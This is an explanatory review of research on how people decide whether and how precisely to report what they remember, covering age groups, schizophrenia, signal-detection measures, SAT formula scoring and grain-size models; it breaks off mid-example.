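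Children generally remember less than adults, but studies disagree about whether what they report is less accurate. Poole and White questioned children and adults two years after an event and found that 20% of what the children reported was wrong, compared with 7% for the adults. But Cassel, Roebers and Bjorklund asked people to recall a short video freely and found hardly any errors at any age from kindergarten to adulthood. Koriat, Goldsmith and colleagues (2001) suggested in *The Credibility of Children's Testimony* that the disagreement might have to do with how children use the option to withhold answers.

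The experimenters tested 160 Israeli schoolchildren, half aged about 7 to 9 and half about 10 to 12. The children watched a five-minute slide show about a family whose cat climbs an electricity pole as they are leaving for a picnic. They then answered 30 questions about it, such as what color the mother's dress was. Some wrote their own answers and others chose among five alternatives. Children who could skip questions gained a point for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, and the points counted towards a prize. The experimenters checked that the children understood these rules.

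| Age and test | Forced report: correct (%) | Free report: accuracy (%) | Free report: quantity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–9, recall | 57.3 | 74.9 | 54.8 |
| 7–9, recognition | 71.0 | 79.9 | 63.8 |
| 10–12, recall | 73.0 | 80.8 | 62.3 |
| 10–12, recognition | 72.3 | 88.1 | 71.8 |

On average, children who could skip questions were 81% accurate and those who had to answer everything were 68% accurate, but the children who could skip had a quantity score 5 points lower. They skipped between six and seven questions each, and got only 24% of those right when the experimenters later made them answer. Even 7-year-olds can therefore withhold many wrong answers, and neither age group withheld more than about two right answers per child.

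But the younger children were still less accurate in free report: 23% of their answers were wrong, compared with 16% for the older children. In recall, memory probably accounts for much of the difference, since the younger children got far fewer answers right when they had to answer every question. In recognition, the two age groups did almost equally well in forced report, yet the option to skip raised accuracy by 16 points for the older children and only 9 for the younger ones. This suggests the younger children were worse at screening their answers. The experiment had no confidence ratings, so it can't show whether they judged their answers less well or made less use of their judgments. Each figure in the table also comes from only 20 children, and different children took the forced and free tests.

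Children may also answer too readily because they think adults expect an answer. Mulder and Vrij told children aged 4 to 10 that "I don't know" was an acceptable reply, and the children gave fewer wrong answers to questions about things that had not happened. When Moston gave similar instructions to children aged 6 to 10, they said "I don't know" more often, but the overall proportion of correct responses did not change. Cassel and colleagues found that even after a reminder that they could say they didn't know, children gave more wrong answers than adults to leading questions.

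More recently, Selmeczy, Kazemi and Ghetti (2021), in *Developmental Differences in Subjective Recollection and Its Role in Decision Making*, tested whether young children act on what they feel they remember. The participants were 79 children, aged 6–7 and 9–10, and 40 young adults. They saw pictures of 80 common objects and then had to say which of two pictures they had seen before. The two pictures showed either different versions of the same object, such as two apples, or different objects, such as an apple they had seen and a new version of a butterfly they had seen. After each choice, participants said whether they remembered specific details of seeing the picture or just found it familiar. Then they put their answer in a "treasure box", to count towards a reward, or in the trash.

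When the two pictures showed the same object, people had to look for small differences, which made them more accurate but less likely to feel that they remembered. They were right 76% of the time, against 65% when the objects were different. But they said they remembered the picture on 68% of the trials with the same object and 82% of those with different objects, and they bet on 73% and 85% of their answers by putting them in the treasure box. All three age groups bet more often when the objects were different, although they made more mistakes in that condition. So even the 6- and 7-year-olds acted on their feeling of remembering, and the problem was in monitoring, because the feeling was misleading.

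In a second experiment, 26 children aged 6–7 and 26 adults could put only 20 of their 40 answers in the treasure box. The adults behaved as before, choosing 75% of their answers when the objects were different and 47% when they were the same. The children now chose 69% in both conditions, but they may still have been acting on their feelings, since they also now said that they remembered the picture about equally often in both (70% and 67%). They continued to choose more of their right answers (74%) than of their wrong ones (59%). Ignoring the difference between the conditions was no disadvantage in this task, because the adults favored the condition where they were less accurate.

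In a third experiment, children had to keep count of the answers they chose, but the original pattern remained. The limit on choices therefore seems to have mattered more than the counting. This may help explain two conflicting results that Selmeczy and colleagues discuss. In 2013, Hembacher and Ghetti had children choose 30 of 96 answers for a reward, and only the 9- and 10-year-olds based their choices on what they felt they remembered. The following year, they let preschoolers decide about every answer separately, and even they sorted their answers by confidence. Young children's control can therefore look much weaker when they have to compare many answers than when they can judge each one separately.

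### Older adults

Old age affects memory, and most researchers agree that it makes reports less accurate. They disagree about whether older people are also worse at judging their answers and choosing which to report.

*Memory, monitoring, and control in the attainment of memory accuracy* (Kelley and Sahakyan, 2003) tested young and older adults on pairs of words, some of them deceptive. For example, when someone who has studied "nurse–dollar" is given "nurse" and a few letters of the other word, "doctor" may come to mind and seem right. On ordinary pairs, older adults did worse than young adults in forced report, but the gap in accuracy narrowed when they could withhold answers. On deceptive pairs, the gap did not narrow and may have widened. Both groups were very overconfident on the deceptive pairs, the older adults more so. The older adults also had poorer resolution on both kinds of pair,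 and they lost more quantity than the young adults when they improved their accuracy.

These results point to poor monitoring, which may itself result from how well people learned the words. In further experiments, Kelley and Sahakyan distracted young adults while they studied the list, and their accuracy and monitoring then looked much like those of the older adults. Someone who has learned a pair poorly may have few details to check an answer against, and may therefore have to rely on whether it feels familiar. Kelley and Sahakyan found no age difference in control, so the older adults seem to have followed their confidence as closely as the young adults did.

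Pansky, Goldsmith and colleagues (2009), in *Memory accuracy in old age*, reached a different conclusion about control. They showed the story about the cat to 20 adults aged 62 to 87 and to 40 young adults, half of whom had to count tones while watching. Everyone answered 30 multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence on a five-point scale from "very cold" to "very hot". The participants then chose which answers to report, gaining ten points for each right answer and losing ten for each wrong one.

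| Measure | Older adults | Young adults, distracted | Young adults, full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced report: correct (%) | 69 | 68 | 84 |
| Free report: accuracy (%) | 87 | 94 | 98 |
| Confidence and correctness (gamma) | .81 | .83 | .92 |
| Confidence and reporting (gamma) | .90 | .96 | .99 |

The tones made the young adults remember as little as the older adults. The tones also made the young adults' monitoring about as poor, which supports Kelley and Sahakyan's explanation. But the distracted young adults still gave more accurate reports than the older adults. The older adults followed their confidence less closely, and they reported more answers (19.7 against 15.9) even though they knew about as many and were about as confident. So the older adults seem to have had both weaker control and a lower criterion.

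The older adults' lower criterion did not hurt their scores in this test. They averaged 143 points and the distracted young adults 138.5, a difference that could easily be chance. The older adults gave about four more answers each, of which roughly two were right and one or two wrong. Because a right answer gained as many points as a wrong one lost, these extra answers nearly canceled out. With a much heavier penalty for errors, the same answers would have given the older adults a lower score than the young adults. It is therefore misleading to treat the older adults' lower accuracy simply as a deficit, because part of it came from a reasonable preference for saying more.

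Weaker control is harder to explain as a preference. Pansky and colleagues linked it to executive functions, the mental abilities people use to plan and adjust their behavior. They gave the older adults a card-sorting test in which the correct rule changes without warning. People who kept following the old rule also relied less on their confidence when choosing which answers to report. The correlation, adjusted for age, was −.67, but it comes from only 20 people, so its size is very uncertain. It also does not show that poor executive functioning caused the weak control.

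The two studies may disagree about control partly because their procedures differed. Kelley and Sahakyan collected each rating just before the decision to report, which may have suggested to people that the decision ought to follow the rating. Pansky and colleagues collected all the ratings first and hid them before people made their decisions, which gave both weak control and changes of mind more chance to show up. If an older person's confidence in an answer shifted between the two phases, her decision would match her old rating less well even if she followed her current confidence perfectly. Koriat and Goldsmith offered this explanation for the slightly weaker correlation on their deceptive questions, and the data from older adults don't rule it out.

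Findings also conflict on whether aging impairs monitoring, though less than they appear to. The review article *Metacognition in Later Adulthood* concludes that aging affects memory but does not materially affect how accurately people monitor basic aspects of learning and remembering. In Pansky and colleagues' experiment, older adults monitored their answers about as well as young adults who remembered equally little, which suggests that aging may not damage monitoring itself. But an older witness who has learned less about an event may still be worse at telling which of her recollections to trust, and that matters to a court whatever the cause.

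### Schizophrenia

Poor monitoring in schizophrenia does not seem to result only from poor memory. Goldsmith and Koriat describe experiments by Moritz and colleagues in which patients had poorer resolution than healthy people or people with other psychiatric conditions, even though the groups had equally good memory scores. The patients were also often highly confident in their wrong answers. By contrast, Pansky and colleagues found no difference in resolution between older and young adults matched for memory.

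In 2001, Danion and colleagues also studied control, giving patients with schizophrenia and healthy people general-knowledge tests in forced and free report. The patients were overconfident, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well (poorer resolution). Their decisions to report or withhold an answer also followed their confidence less closely, with a gamma correlation of .83 compared with .94 for the healthy group. The patients still relied heavily on their confidence, because when a reported answer and a withheld one differed in confidence, the reported one had the higher confidence about 92% of the time, compared with 97% for healthy people. Since the patients also had poorer resolution, it is hard to say how much their weaker control added to their errors.

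Koren and colleagues found signs that control matters outside memory tests. They gave the card-sorting test to patients having their first episode of schizophrenia. After each sort, the patients rated their confidence that it was correct and decided whether it should count towards their payment. Patients with higher control sensitivity, meaning that their decisions followed their confidence more closely, tended to have better insight into their illness. Control sensitivity was more strongly related to insight than any standard neuropsychological measure in the study was. The patients were not recalling anything, so the result may reflect a general difficulty in acting on one's own judgment.

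The link between confidence and decisions can also weaken temporarily in healthy people. Massin-Krauss, Bacon and Danion gave healthy volunteers the sedative lorazepam and found effects similar to those in the patients with schizophrenia.

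## How can monitoring, guessing and caution be measured separately?

Suppose three students take a free-report test of 100 questions. Each reports 60 answers, of which 48 are right, so all three score 48% for quantity and 80% for accuracy. The tester then makes them answer the 40 questions they skipped. Anna gets 12 of these right, Ben gets 2 and Clara gets 32, which brings their totals to 60, 50 and 80. Ben knew the least, but he had withheld almost no right answers. Clara knew the most, but the answers she withheld were right as often as those she reported, so her choice of which questions to skip was no better than random.

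Researchers who compare children with adults, or patients with healthy people, face the problem of separating memory, monitoring and the report criterion. Psychologists have two main methods for doing this, and both measure memory by the share of answers that are correct in forced report.

### Quantity-accuracy profiles

Koriat and Goldsmith devised the quantity-accuracy profile for experiments in which people take the same test in forced and free report. The researchers use a person's forced answers and confidence ratings to calculate what that person's quantity and accuracy would be at every possible criterion. They plot both scores against the criterion, then mark the person's actual free-report scores at the person's estimated criterion.

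Suppose that Anna rated her 100 answers like this:

| Confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36 | 4 |
| 60% | 12 | 8 |
| 40% | 8 | 12 |
| 20% | 4 | 16 |

She is perfectly calibrated, and she reported every answer she rated 60% or higher. The next table gives her results at that criterion and at the other criteria she could have used. The quantity and accuracy columns make up her profile, and the last three columns belong to the second method.

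| Lowest confidence reported | Right | Wrong | Quantity (%) | Accuracy (%) | Hit rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (everything) | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 40% | 56 | 24 | 56 | 70 | 93 | 60 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 48 | 12 | 48 | 80 | 80 | 30 | 1.37 |
| 90% | 36 | 4 | 36 | 90 | 60 | 10 | 1.53 |

Koriat and Goldsmith drew such profiles for the students in their first 1996 experiment. In recall, accuracy jumped as soon as the students dropped their worst answers, and quantity hardly fell. In recognition, the first step up in the criterion raised accuracy less and lowered quantity by about as much. At high criteria, though, students could be as accurate in recognition as in recall.

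Individual profiles differed. Two students tested on recall had nearly the same forced-report score, but one had about twice the resolution of the other and could reach much higher accuracy. Another student could easily reach perfect accuracy but was underconfident, and withheld many right answers when errors cost ten shekels. We can't judge from a profile whose memory is best, because that depends on what the report is for. Koriat and Goldsmith remark that for the key witness in a capital trial, where accuracy matters most, they might prefer a student who could supply fewer right answers to one who could supply more.

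### Hits and false alarms

Philip Higham, a psychologist at the University of Southampton, uses signal detection theory instead. The theory covers judgments made from noisy evidence, such as whether a faint sound was present. It measures how well people can tell a signal from noise separately from how readily they say "yes". In an ordinary memory experiment, the experimenter decides what counts as a signal, such as the words that were on a list. In type-2 signal detection, the signals are a person's own right answers and the noise is their wrong ones. Reporting a right answer is a hit, and reporting a wrong one is a false alarm.

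The hit rate is the share of a person's right answers that they report, and the false-alarm rate is the share of their wrong answers that they report. Anna reported 48 of her 60 right answers (80%) and 12 of her 40 wrong ones (30%). A common index of how well she tells them apart is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For Anna this is 0.84 − (−0.52), or about 1.37. Ben's rates are 96% and 24%, so his d′ is 2.46. Clara's are both 60%, so hers is zero.

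The formula is based on two bell curves, one for how correct a person's right answers feel to them and one for how correct their wrong answers feel. If the curves are normal and equally wide, d′ is the distance between their peaks. A second index, c, shows where the report criterion lies relative to the midpoint between the peaks. It equals −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. Anna's value is −0.16, so she answers slightly more readily than she would if her criterion were at the midpoint.

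In an ordinary recognition experiment d′ measures memory, but here it measures monitoring, so it can't serve as a memory score corrected for guessing. It also assumes two normal curves of equal width. With such curves, d′ would not change with the criterion, but Anna's d′ would rise from 1.25 to 1.53 if she raised her criterion from 40% to 90%, even though her answers and her confidence in them stayed the same.

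Up to this point the two methods differ mainly in presentation. If f is the share right in forced report, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

quantity = f × H, and accuracy = f × H / [f × H + (1 − f) × F].

For Anna, quantity is .60 × .80 = .48, and accuracy is .48 / (.48 + .40 × .30) = .80. Anyone who knows f can convert one pair of scores into the other.

### Formula scoring and the SAT

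Higham used his method to question formula scoring, which usually deducts 1/(k − 1) points for each wrong answer to a multiple-choice question with k alternatives. Formula scoring assumes that a student knows K of the N answers and guesses blindly at the rest. On average, she guesses (N − K)/k of them right and (N − K)(k − 1)/k wrong. The deductions then total (N − K)/k points, which cancels the points from her correct guesses and leaves a score of K, the number she knew.

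This is a threshold model, in which a student either knows an answer or has no idea. Her lucky guesses should feel no different from her unlucky ones, so lowering her criterion should let in the same share of both. A plot of her hit rate against her false-alarm rate at different criteria, called a type-2 ROC curve, should be a straight line once she has reported everything she knows. If she has partial knowledge, the curve should bend. In Anna's figures, a straight line from her strictest criterion to forced report would give a hit rate of 69% at a false-alarm rate of 30%, but her actual hit rate there is 80%.

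*No Special K!* (Higham, 2007) reports two experiments with questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. Some people lost 0.25 points for each error and others lost 4. If a right answer earns one point, the best criterion under the payoff rule is .20 for the small penalty and .80 for the large one. Anna would score 50 points by answering everything under the small penalty. Doing the same under the large one would give her −100 points, so she should report only her 90% answers and score 20.

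In the first experiment, people went back to the questions they had left blank and gave their best guesses. In the second, they answered every question once and marked each answer "go for points" or "guess", so they didn't get a second attempt at questions they would have skipped. The two procedures gave very similar results. The second experiment also collected confidence ratings, which Higham used to plot ROC curves. He concluded that the threshold model was inadequate and that two normal curves of equal width described SAT performance better.

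Brady, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, found a related problem in research on visual working memory. A threshold-based measure of memory capacity rose by roughly 30% when people's criteria shifted, although their memory had not changed. Threshold models still have support in research on recognition memory, where they fit the results of some experiments better than a continuous model does. But students taking exams can often rule out an alternative or two, so it was never very plausible that they have no partial knowledge.

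If Higham is right, a formula score depends on what a student knows, how well she judges her answers and how cautious she is. Higham and Michelle Arnold had found that psychology students skipped 25% of the questions on their course exams when they should have skipped about 10%, and that they had not improved by the third exam.

Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo (2013), in *A Little Bias Goes a Long Way*, tested whether students would score higher if they were told how many answers to mark as guesses. In the first experiment, 24 students took three true-false tests, gaining a point for each right answer and losing one for each wrong answer. They marked 32% of their answers as guesses, but the best share, calculated from d′ and the number they got right, averaged 12%. After each test, the experimenters told them how many answers to mark as guesses, and the students changed which answers they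 had marked but not the answers themselves. Their average score rose from 43% to 48% of the maximum. They would have scored 45% if every answer had counted. In a second experiment, 48 students chose between two possible answers, and their average score rose from 54% to 61%. They would have scored 58% if every answer had counted.

In the second experiment, the answers that students still marked as guesses after the advice were right only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. This may explain how the students could beat a policy of answering everything, even though a blind guess should break even on average under formula scoring. Arnold and her colleagues see the low accuracy as evidence that students seldom guess blindly and can reason their way to a wrong answer.

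Another possible explanation is that luck alone left mostly wrong answers in the "guess" category. The experimenters worked out the best number of guesses from each student's right and wrong answers on the same test. They would therefore tend to tell students whose guesses had turned out wrong to withhold more of them, and students whose guesses had turned out right to report more.

The third experiment avoids this problem. Forty-eight students took three tests with four alternatives per question, and half of them adjusted their second test using advice calculated from their first. These students' scores improved, but were not reliably higher than if they had answered every question. Arnold and colleagues attribute this to the smaller penalty, a third of a point, which meant that answering too many questions lowered scores less, but another explanation is possible. The advice also had some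 lasting effect, since the students who had received it skipped fewer questions on the third test, while the others did not.

The experimenters estimate that a single student who followed the advice would have moved up about 11 percentile ranks on average, even though the gains look small. Advice to answer everything would be simpler to give, and in the second and third experiments it would also have produced better scores than the students' own choices. The better policy for a student depends partly on her monitoring. When the experimenters compared the two policies, students with a high d′ tended to rank higher if everyone skipped the recommended number than if everyone answered everything, and the reverse was true of students with a low d′.

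### What does a lower confidence rating mean?

The two methods can disagree about how cautious someone is. Suppose Dan gives the same answers as Anna and reports the same ones, but all his ratings are half of hers, so he writes 30% where she writes 60%. On Koriat and Goldsmith's method, his criterion is 30%, half as strict as Anna's, and he is underconfident by 30 points. On Higham's method, he and Anna get identical scores because they have the same hits and false alarms.

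Higham's method is right if Dan feels as sure as Anna and only uses smaller numbers (a scaling difference), while Koriat and Goldsmith's is right if he feels less sure and reports the answers anyway.

In Higham's SAT research, people who were told whether their answers were correct appeared to use a lower criterion than people who were not. *Accuracy discrimination and type-2 signal detection theory* (Higham, 2011) argued that the feedback had only changed how people used the rating scale. Goldsmith replied in the same book that this was an odd effect for feedback to have. He thought it more likely that learning about their mistakes had made people less sure of their answers, and that they had relaxed their criterion to keep answering a reasonable number of questions. This seems plausible, but the study lacked some of the data needed to check it, such as average confidence.

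Higham's method can make the opposite error. Suppose misleading information makes Anna surer of the 20 answers she rated 40%, so she now rates them 60%. She still reports every answer rated 60% or above, so she now reports 80 answers. Her c falls from −0.16 to −0.88, as if she had become much less cautious. A quantity-accuracy profile would correctly show that her criterion stayed the same and her confidence rose. Goldsmith considers this the greater danger because many experiments on false memories deliberately make people surer of wrong answers, and his argument is convincing for those experiments.

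Goldsmith also offers a partial check. If people merely start writing lower confidence ratings, their estimated criterion and average confidence should fall together, so scaling alone can't explain a lower criterion without lower average confidence. When both fall, the ratings can't show whether scaling is the cause, and researchers have to judge which explanation is more plausible.

The disagreement about ratings is therefore substantive, because it concerns whether over- and underconfidence are failures of monitoring or just ways of using a scale. A disagreement about control is also substantive. Signal detection theory assumes that people base their decisions on how correct an answer feels, and Higham's method has no separate measure of whether they do. A researcher using it alone would have missed the weaker control sensitivity of the patients with schizophrenia. The choice of index for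 resolution matters less to the dispute, since Goldsmith is willing to use d′ in his own method if it proves better.

### Gamma, the type-2 area and meta-d′

To calculate gamma, researchers compare every right answer with every wrong one. Anna's 60 right and 40 wrong answers make 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,760 of them, the wrong answer does in 240, and the other 400 are ties. Gamma leaves out the ties:

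(1,760 − 240) / (1,760 + 240) = .76.

Because gamma leaves out ties, it can be higher for cruder ratings. If Anna had only sorted her answers into those she would report and those she would withhold, her gamma would be .81, although we would know less about her confidence.

Koriat and Goldsmith note that gamma is not biased by how many answers a person gets right, but it can depend on the criterion for reporting an answer. Suppose a person's confidence in her right and wrong answers follows two normal curves of equal width, with a d′ of 1. If she sets her criterion midway between the curves, the gamma between her decisions to report and the correctness of her answers is .67. If she becomes so strict that she reports only 2% of her wrong answers, gamma rises to .79, although she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

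Koriat and Goldsmith therefore also reported an index called ANDI, which estimates how much of the variation in correctness a person's confidence accounts for. In their first experiment, ANDI was .61 for recall and .30 for recognition, a much larger gap than the gap in gamma.

The area under the type-2 ROC curve, which researchers also use for language models, counts each tie as half a success. Anna's area is (1,760 + 200) / 2,400, or .82, where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The area uses all her confidence levels, so it doesn't depend on which one she chooses as her report criterion. It also doesn't require normal distributions.

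The main weakness of the type-2 area is that it depends on how well people perform the task. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, explain why for tasks with two choices, such as deciding which of two kinds of picture appeared. The evidence behind a choice also limits how well a person can judge whether it was right. If someone bases her confidence on all of that evidence and has no bias towards either choice, her type-2 area is about .66 when her d′ for the task is 1, and .80 when it is 2. She seems to judge her answers better in the easier task, although she uses the evidence equally well in both.

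The area can also shrink when people apply different confidence standards to the two choices. In one of Maniscalco and Lau's examples, a person with a task d′ of 2 gives high confidence to 59% of her right answers and 14% of her wrong ones. If she becomes stricter about one choice and more lenient about the other, the share of right answers given high confidence can fall to 54% while the share of wrong ones stays at 14%.

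Maniscalco and Lau's own measure, meta-d′, is meant to deal with both problems. Using the confidence ratings for each of the two choices separately, they estimate what task d′ would produce those ratings if the person used all the evidence. If someone has a d′ of 2 but a meta-d′ of 1, their ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal judge with a d′ of 1. Researchers can then compare the ratings of people who differ in how well they do the task.

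But meta-d′ works only if its model of the task is right. Maniscalco and Lau show that if one kind of picture produces more variable evidence than the other, a person can seem better at telling when one of her two choices is correct than when the other is, even if she isn't. The measure also needs a task with two choices, so it doesn't suit a question like "Who composed the 'Moonlight' Sonata?" when people have to produce the answer themselves.

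Maniscalco and Lau also object to Higham's assumption that the evidence behind right and wrong answers follows normal curves. In a two-choice task, if each kind of picture produces normally distributed evidence, the evidence behind right and wrong answers can't be normally distributed. They cite an experiment in which the assumption fitted the data poorly. This doesn't overturn Higham's result, because SAT questions usually have more than two alternatives, but it is a reason to check his model before applying it to other tasks.

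For general-knowledge questions, the type-2 area is probably the safest of the three measures, as long as researchers compare groups that know about the same number of answers, such as the older adults and the distracted young adults.

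## How do people choose how precise an answer to give?

In the experiments described so far, people could avoid a mistake only by not answering. Outside a test, people can often be vague instead. A witness who doesn't know that an accident happened at 5:17 may still know that it was between 5:00 and 5:30, or at least in the late afternoon. Psychologists call the precision of an answer its grain size, so "5:17" has a fine grain and "late afternoon" a coarse one.

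A less precise answer is more likely to be true because it covers more possibilities, but it tells the listener less. A witness who swears to tell the whole truth and nothing but the truth may therefore be unable to do both, since an answer like "between noon and midnight" is unlikely to be false but leaves out the exact time.

### Being right and being informative

Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), described choosing how precise to be as a tradeoff between accuracy and informativeness. A forecast that inflation will be between 0% and 80% would almost certainly be correct, but it is too vague to be useful. In three studies, they asked people to rank estimates that differed in width and in how close they came to the truth. Both affected the rankings, and an estimate could make up for being less accurate by being more precise.

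They measured informativeness by the logarithm of the width, so that doubling a range costs the same whether it goes from 1 to 2 or from 10 to 20. A simple score of this kind, in which lower is better, is

e/g + α ln g,

where e is the distance from the middle of the estimate to the true value, g is the width, and α is the weight the listener puts on informativeness. Suppose that inflation turns out to be 5% and that α is 1. The estimate "3% to 4%" is wrong, but it scores 1.5. The estimate "0% to 80%" is right and scores 4.8. A listener who judges estimates in this way will prefer the wrong one.

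Speakers seem to have similar preferences. In 1997 Yaniv and Foster asked people to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, using ranges wide enough that 95% of them would contain the true value. Fewer than half of the ranges did. *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Ackerman and Goldsmith, 2008) gives the share as 47%, while *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) gives 43%. The ranges would have had to be about 17 times as wide to reach 95%.

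Overconfidence is the usual explanation for why people give narrow ranges. Yaniv and Foster suggested that people may also be unwilling to give an answer so wide that it sounds ridiculous, even when the instructions call for one. Mandelkern and a co-author have since argued similarly that narrow ranges can be sensible guesses from people who want to be informative, and don't necessarily show overconfidence.

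One way to test whether people simply dislike giving wide ranges is to ask for the same knowledge without requiring them to state one. In a dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, Haran used a method called SPIES, in which people divide their probability among several ranges that together cover all possible values, and the experimenter works out an interval from these probabilities. These intervals were wider and better calibrated than the ones people gave directly, which is consistent with such a dislike. But people who had used SPIES on one question also gave better-calibrated intervals when they then answered an unrelated question directly, so the method seems to change how people think about a quantity as well as how they report it.

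Even when ranges are too narrow, a listener can use their width to estimate roughly how large an error to expect. Yaniv and Foster found that the middle of a wider range tended to be further from the truth, with an average correlation of about .75 between width and distance. But precision can mislead a listener about whether the range contains the truth. *Inferring accuracy for judges and items* (1997) reports that people who gave narrower ranges were right less often, although questions that drew narrower ranges were answered correctly more often. This makes sense if some people are bolder than others and some questions are about things that most people know well.

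### Good enough or best?

Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer extended the earlier model of withholding to grain size. In their satisficing model, a person gives the most precise answer that passes a confidence criterion. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. A witness who wants to be 90% sure might consider the time of the accident to the exact minute, then to the nearest five minutes, then to the nearest quarter of an hour, and give the first answer that meets her criterion.

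In the rival model, people maximize expected utility. They weigh how likely each possible answer is to be right against how much it would be worth, and give the one with the highest expected value. Suppose that a right answer earns F if it is fine and C if it is coarse, and that any wrong answer costs L. If the person's confidence in the two answers is p and q, the fine answer is the better choice when

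p/q > (C + L) / (F + L).

The satisficing rule uses only p, the person's confidence in the fine answer, while the utility rule uses the ratio of p to q, their confidence in the coarse answer. Suppose two students must date the fall of the Berlin Wall to within either two years or ten. Both are 50% sure of their two-year answer, but one is 60% sure of her ten-year answer and the other is 95% sure. If a correct fine answer earns two shekels, a correct coarse one earns one, and an error costs one, the utility rule favors the fine answer when the ratio is above two thirds. The first student's ratio is .83 and the second's is .53, so the first should give the two-year answer and the second the ten-year answer. Under the satisficing rule, they should make the same choice if they have the same criterion.

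### Three experiments with two grain sizes

Goldsmith and colleagues wrote 40 general-knowledge questions with numerical answers. In the first experiment, 40 students answered each question twice, once with an exact number or a narrow range and once with a range about five times as wide on average. They then imagined being expert witnesses before a government committee and chose which of their two answers to give. They couldn't skip questions, so any loss from being careful would show up as lower precision, not lower quantity.

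The fine answers were right 32% of the time, the coarse ones 75% and the chosen ones 59%. The students chose the fine answer for 41% of the questions. They would have chosen nearly all coarse answers if they had cared only about being right, and all fine ones if they had cared only about being informative.

They also chose with some skill. The fine answers they gave were right 50% of the time, compared with only 21% for the fine answers they passed over. This hardly raised their overall accuracy, because picking the same number of coarse answers at random would have given about 57%. But they did gain precision, as about 20% of the questions got an answer that was both fine and right, compared with the 13% expected from choosing at random.

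In the second experiment, 32 other students also rated how likely each answer was to be right.

| Answers | Correct (%) | Average confidence (%) | Correct when confidence was 100% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 28 | 45 | 69 |
| Coarse | 65 | 71 | 81 |

The students were overconfident by 17 percentage points for fine answers and 6 for coarse ones. At the same level of confidence, a coarse answer was about 26 percentage points more likely to be right than a fine one. The students seem to have judged mainly whether they knew something about the topic, without allowing enough for how much more likely a wide range is to contain the right answer. This would push them towards answers that are too precise. The fine answers they chose to give had an average confidence of 77%, but about 55% were right.

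The experimenters chose the widths, so a dislike of sounding vague can't explain this overconfidence. But it was much smaller than the gap of about 50 points in Yaniv and Foster's study, where people chose the widths themselves. The comparison is rough because the questions and tasks differed, but it suggests that both explanations of the narrow ranges are partly right.

Resolution was only moderate. The gamma correlation between confidence and correctness was .48 for fine answers and .47 for coarse ones, far below the .87 in Koriat and Goldsmith's recall test. One reason may be that people often have to work out a number rather than simply recall it, so they have fewer of the clear successes and complete blanks that make recalled names easy to judge.

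### Payoffs for precision

The third experiment offered more money for precise answers. A correct fine answer earned five shekels on half of the questions and two on the other half. A correct coarse answer always earned one shekel, and a wrong answer lost one. By the utility rule, students should have given the fine answer to a five-shekel question when their confidence in it was more than a third of their confidence in the coarse answer. For a two-shekel question, the threshold was two thirds.

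| | Two shekels for a fine answer | Five shekels for a fine answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine answers chosen (%) | 19 | 29 |
| Fine answers given: correct (%) | 65 | 45 |
| Estimated confidence criterion | .74 | .58 |
| Choices matched by satisficing rule (%) | 93 | 88 |
| Ratio of confidence required by utility rule | .67 | .33 |
| Estimated ratio | .80 | .69 |
| Choices matched by utility rule (%) | 77 | 75 |

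The higher reward made students choose more fine answers and accept a lower chance of being right. The satisficing rule matched about 90% of their choices on average. The utility rule matched about 76%, even though the experimenters had let the required ratio vary from student to student to give that rule a fair chance. Always predicting the coarse answer would have done about as well as the utility rule, because students chose the coarse answer 76% of the time.

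The students' ratings support the same conclusion. In both experiments with ratings, confidence in the fine answer was by far the best predictor of which answer a student chose. Under the utility rule, people should be more likely to choose the coarse answer when they are surer of it. But among fine answers rated with equal confidence, students were slightly more likely to choose the fine answer when they were surer of the coarse one. Goldsmith and colleagues suggest that people may rely on a general feeling of confidence about the question. Noise in the ratings might also explain the result. If a rating of 60% can stand for anything from 50% to 70%, a student's rating of the coarse answer is further evidence of how sure she really was of the fine one. In that case, the result would be weaker evidence against the utility model.

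People may satisfice to avoid working out the value of every possible answer. But it was a poor way to earn money here. The students' confidence averaged 35% for fine answers and 60% for coarse ones, a ratio well above one third. By their own estimates, they should probably have given fine answers to most of the five-shekel questions, but they did so for only 29%.

The students' choices still earned them 14.6 shekels per 40 questions, compared with 9.3 for always giving the coarse answer and 3.5 for always giving the fine one. Nearly all of this came from choosing the right questions to answer precisely. When the experimenters rescored the same choices with the two payoff schedules swapped, the total was 14.0 shekels. The students had adjusted to the rewards in the right direction, but too little to change their earnings much.

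Offering only two fixed grain sizes is also a narrow test of a model in which people search through many, so Goldsmith and colleagues asked five more people to think aloud while answering ten of the questions however they liked. Some started with a single number and widened it, and others started with something vague and narrowed it. Asked how old President Kennedy was when he died, a person might recall that he was young, settle on a little over 40, and end with "between 40 and 45" (he was 46). People preferred round units such as decades, and none of them seemed to compare the value of several answers. The satisficing model can't explain why they sometimes just said they didn't know when they could easily have given a very wide range that was sure to be right.

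### When no answer is good enough

According to the satisficing model, a person who knows almost nothing should give an absurdly vague answer. For example, she might have to say that Disney's *Snow White* came out "sometime between 1880 and 1970" to be 80% sure. Ackerman and Goldsmith doubted that people do this and added an informativeness criterion, the coarsest answer that a person considers acceptable. In their dual-criterion model, people give the most precise answer that meets both the confidence and informativeness criteria.

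How precise an answer needs to be depends on the question and on who is asking. Ackerman and Goldsmith had three Israeli students judge possible answers to questions. The students thought a 30-year range was reasonable for when Franklin Roosevelt was first elected president of the United States, but not for when David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, came to the country. They accepted a range of 15 for the number of countries in Africa but thought it too wide for Kennedy's age.

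Suppose that two people are asked how many countries there are in Africa. Both want to be at least 65% sure, and neither would give a range wider than 15. These are their levels of confidence in the best answer they can give at each width:

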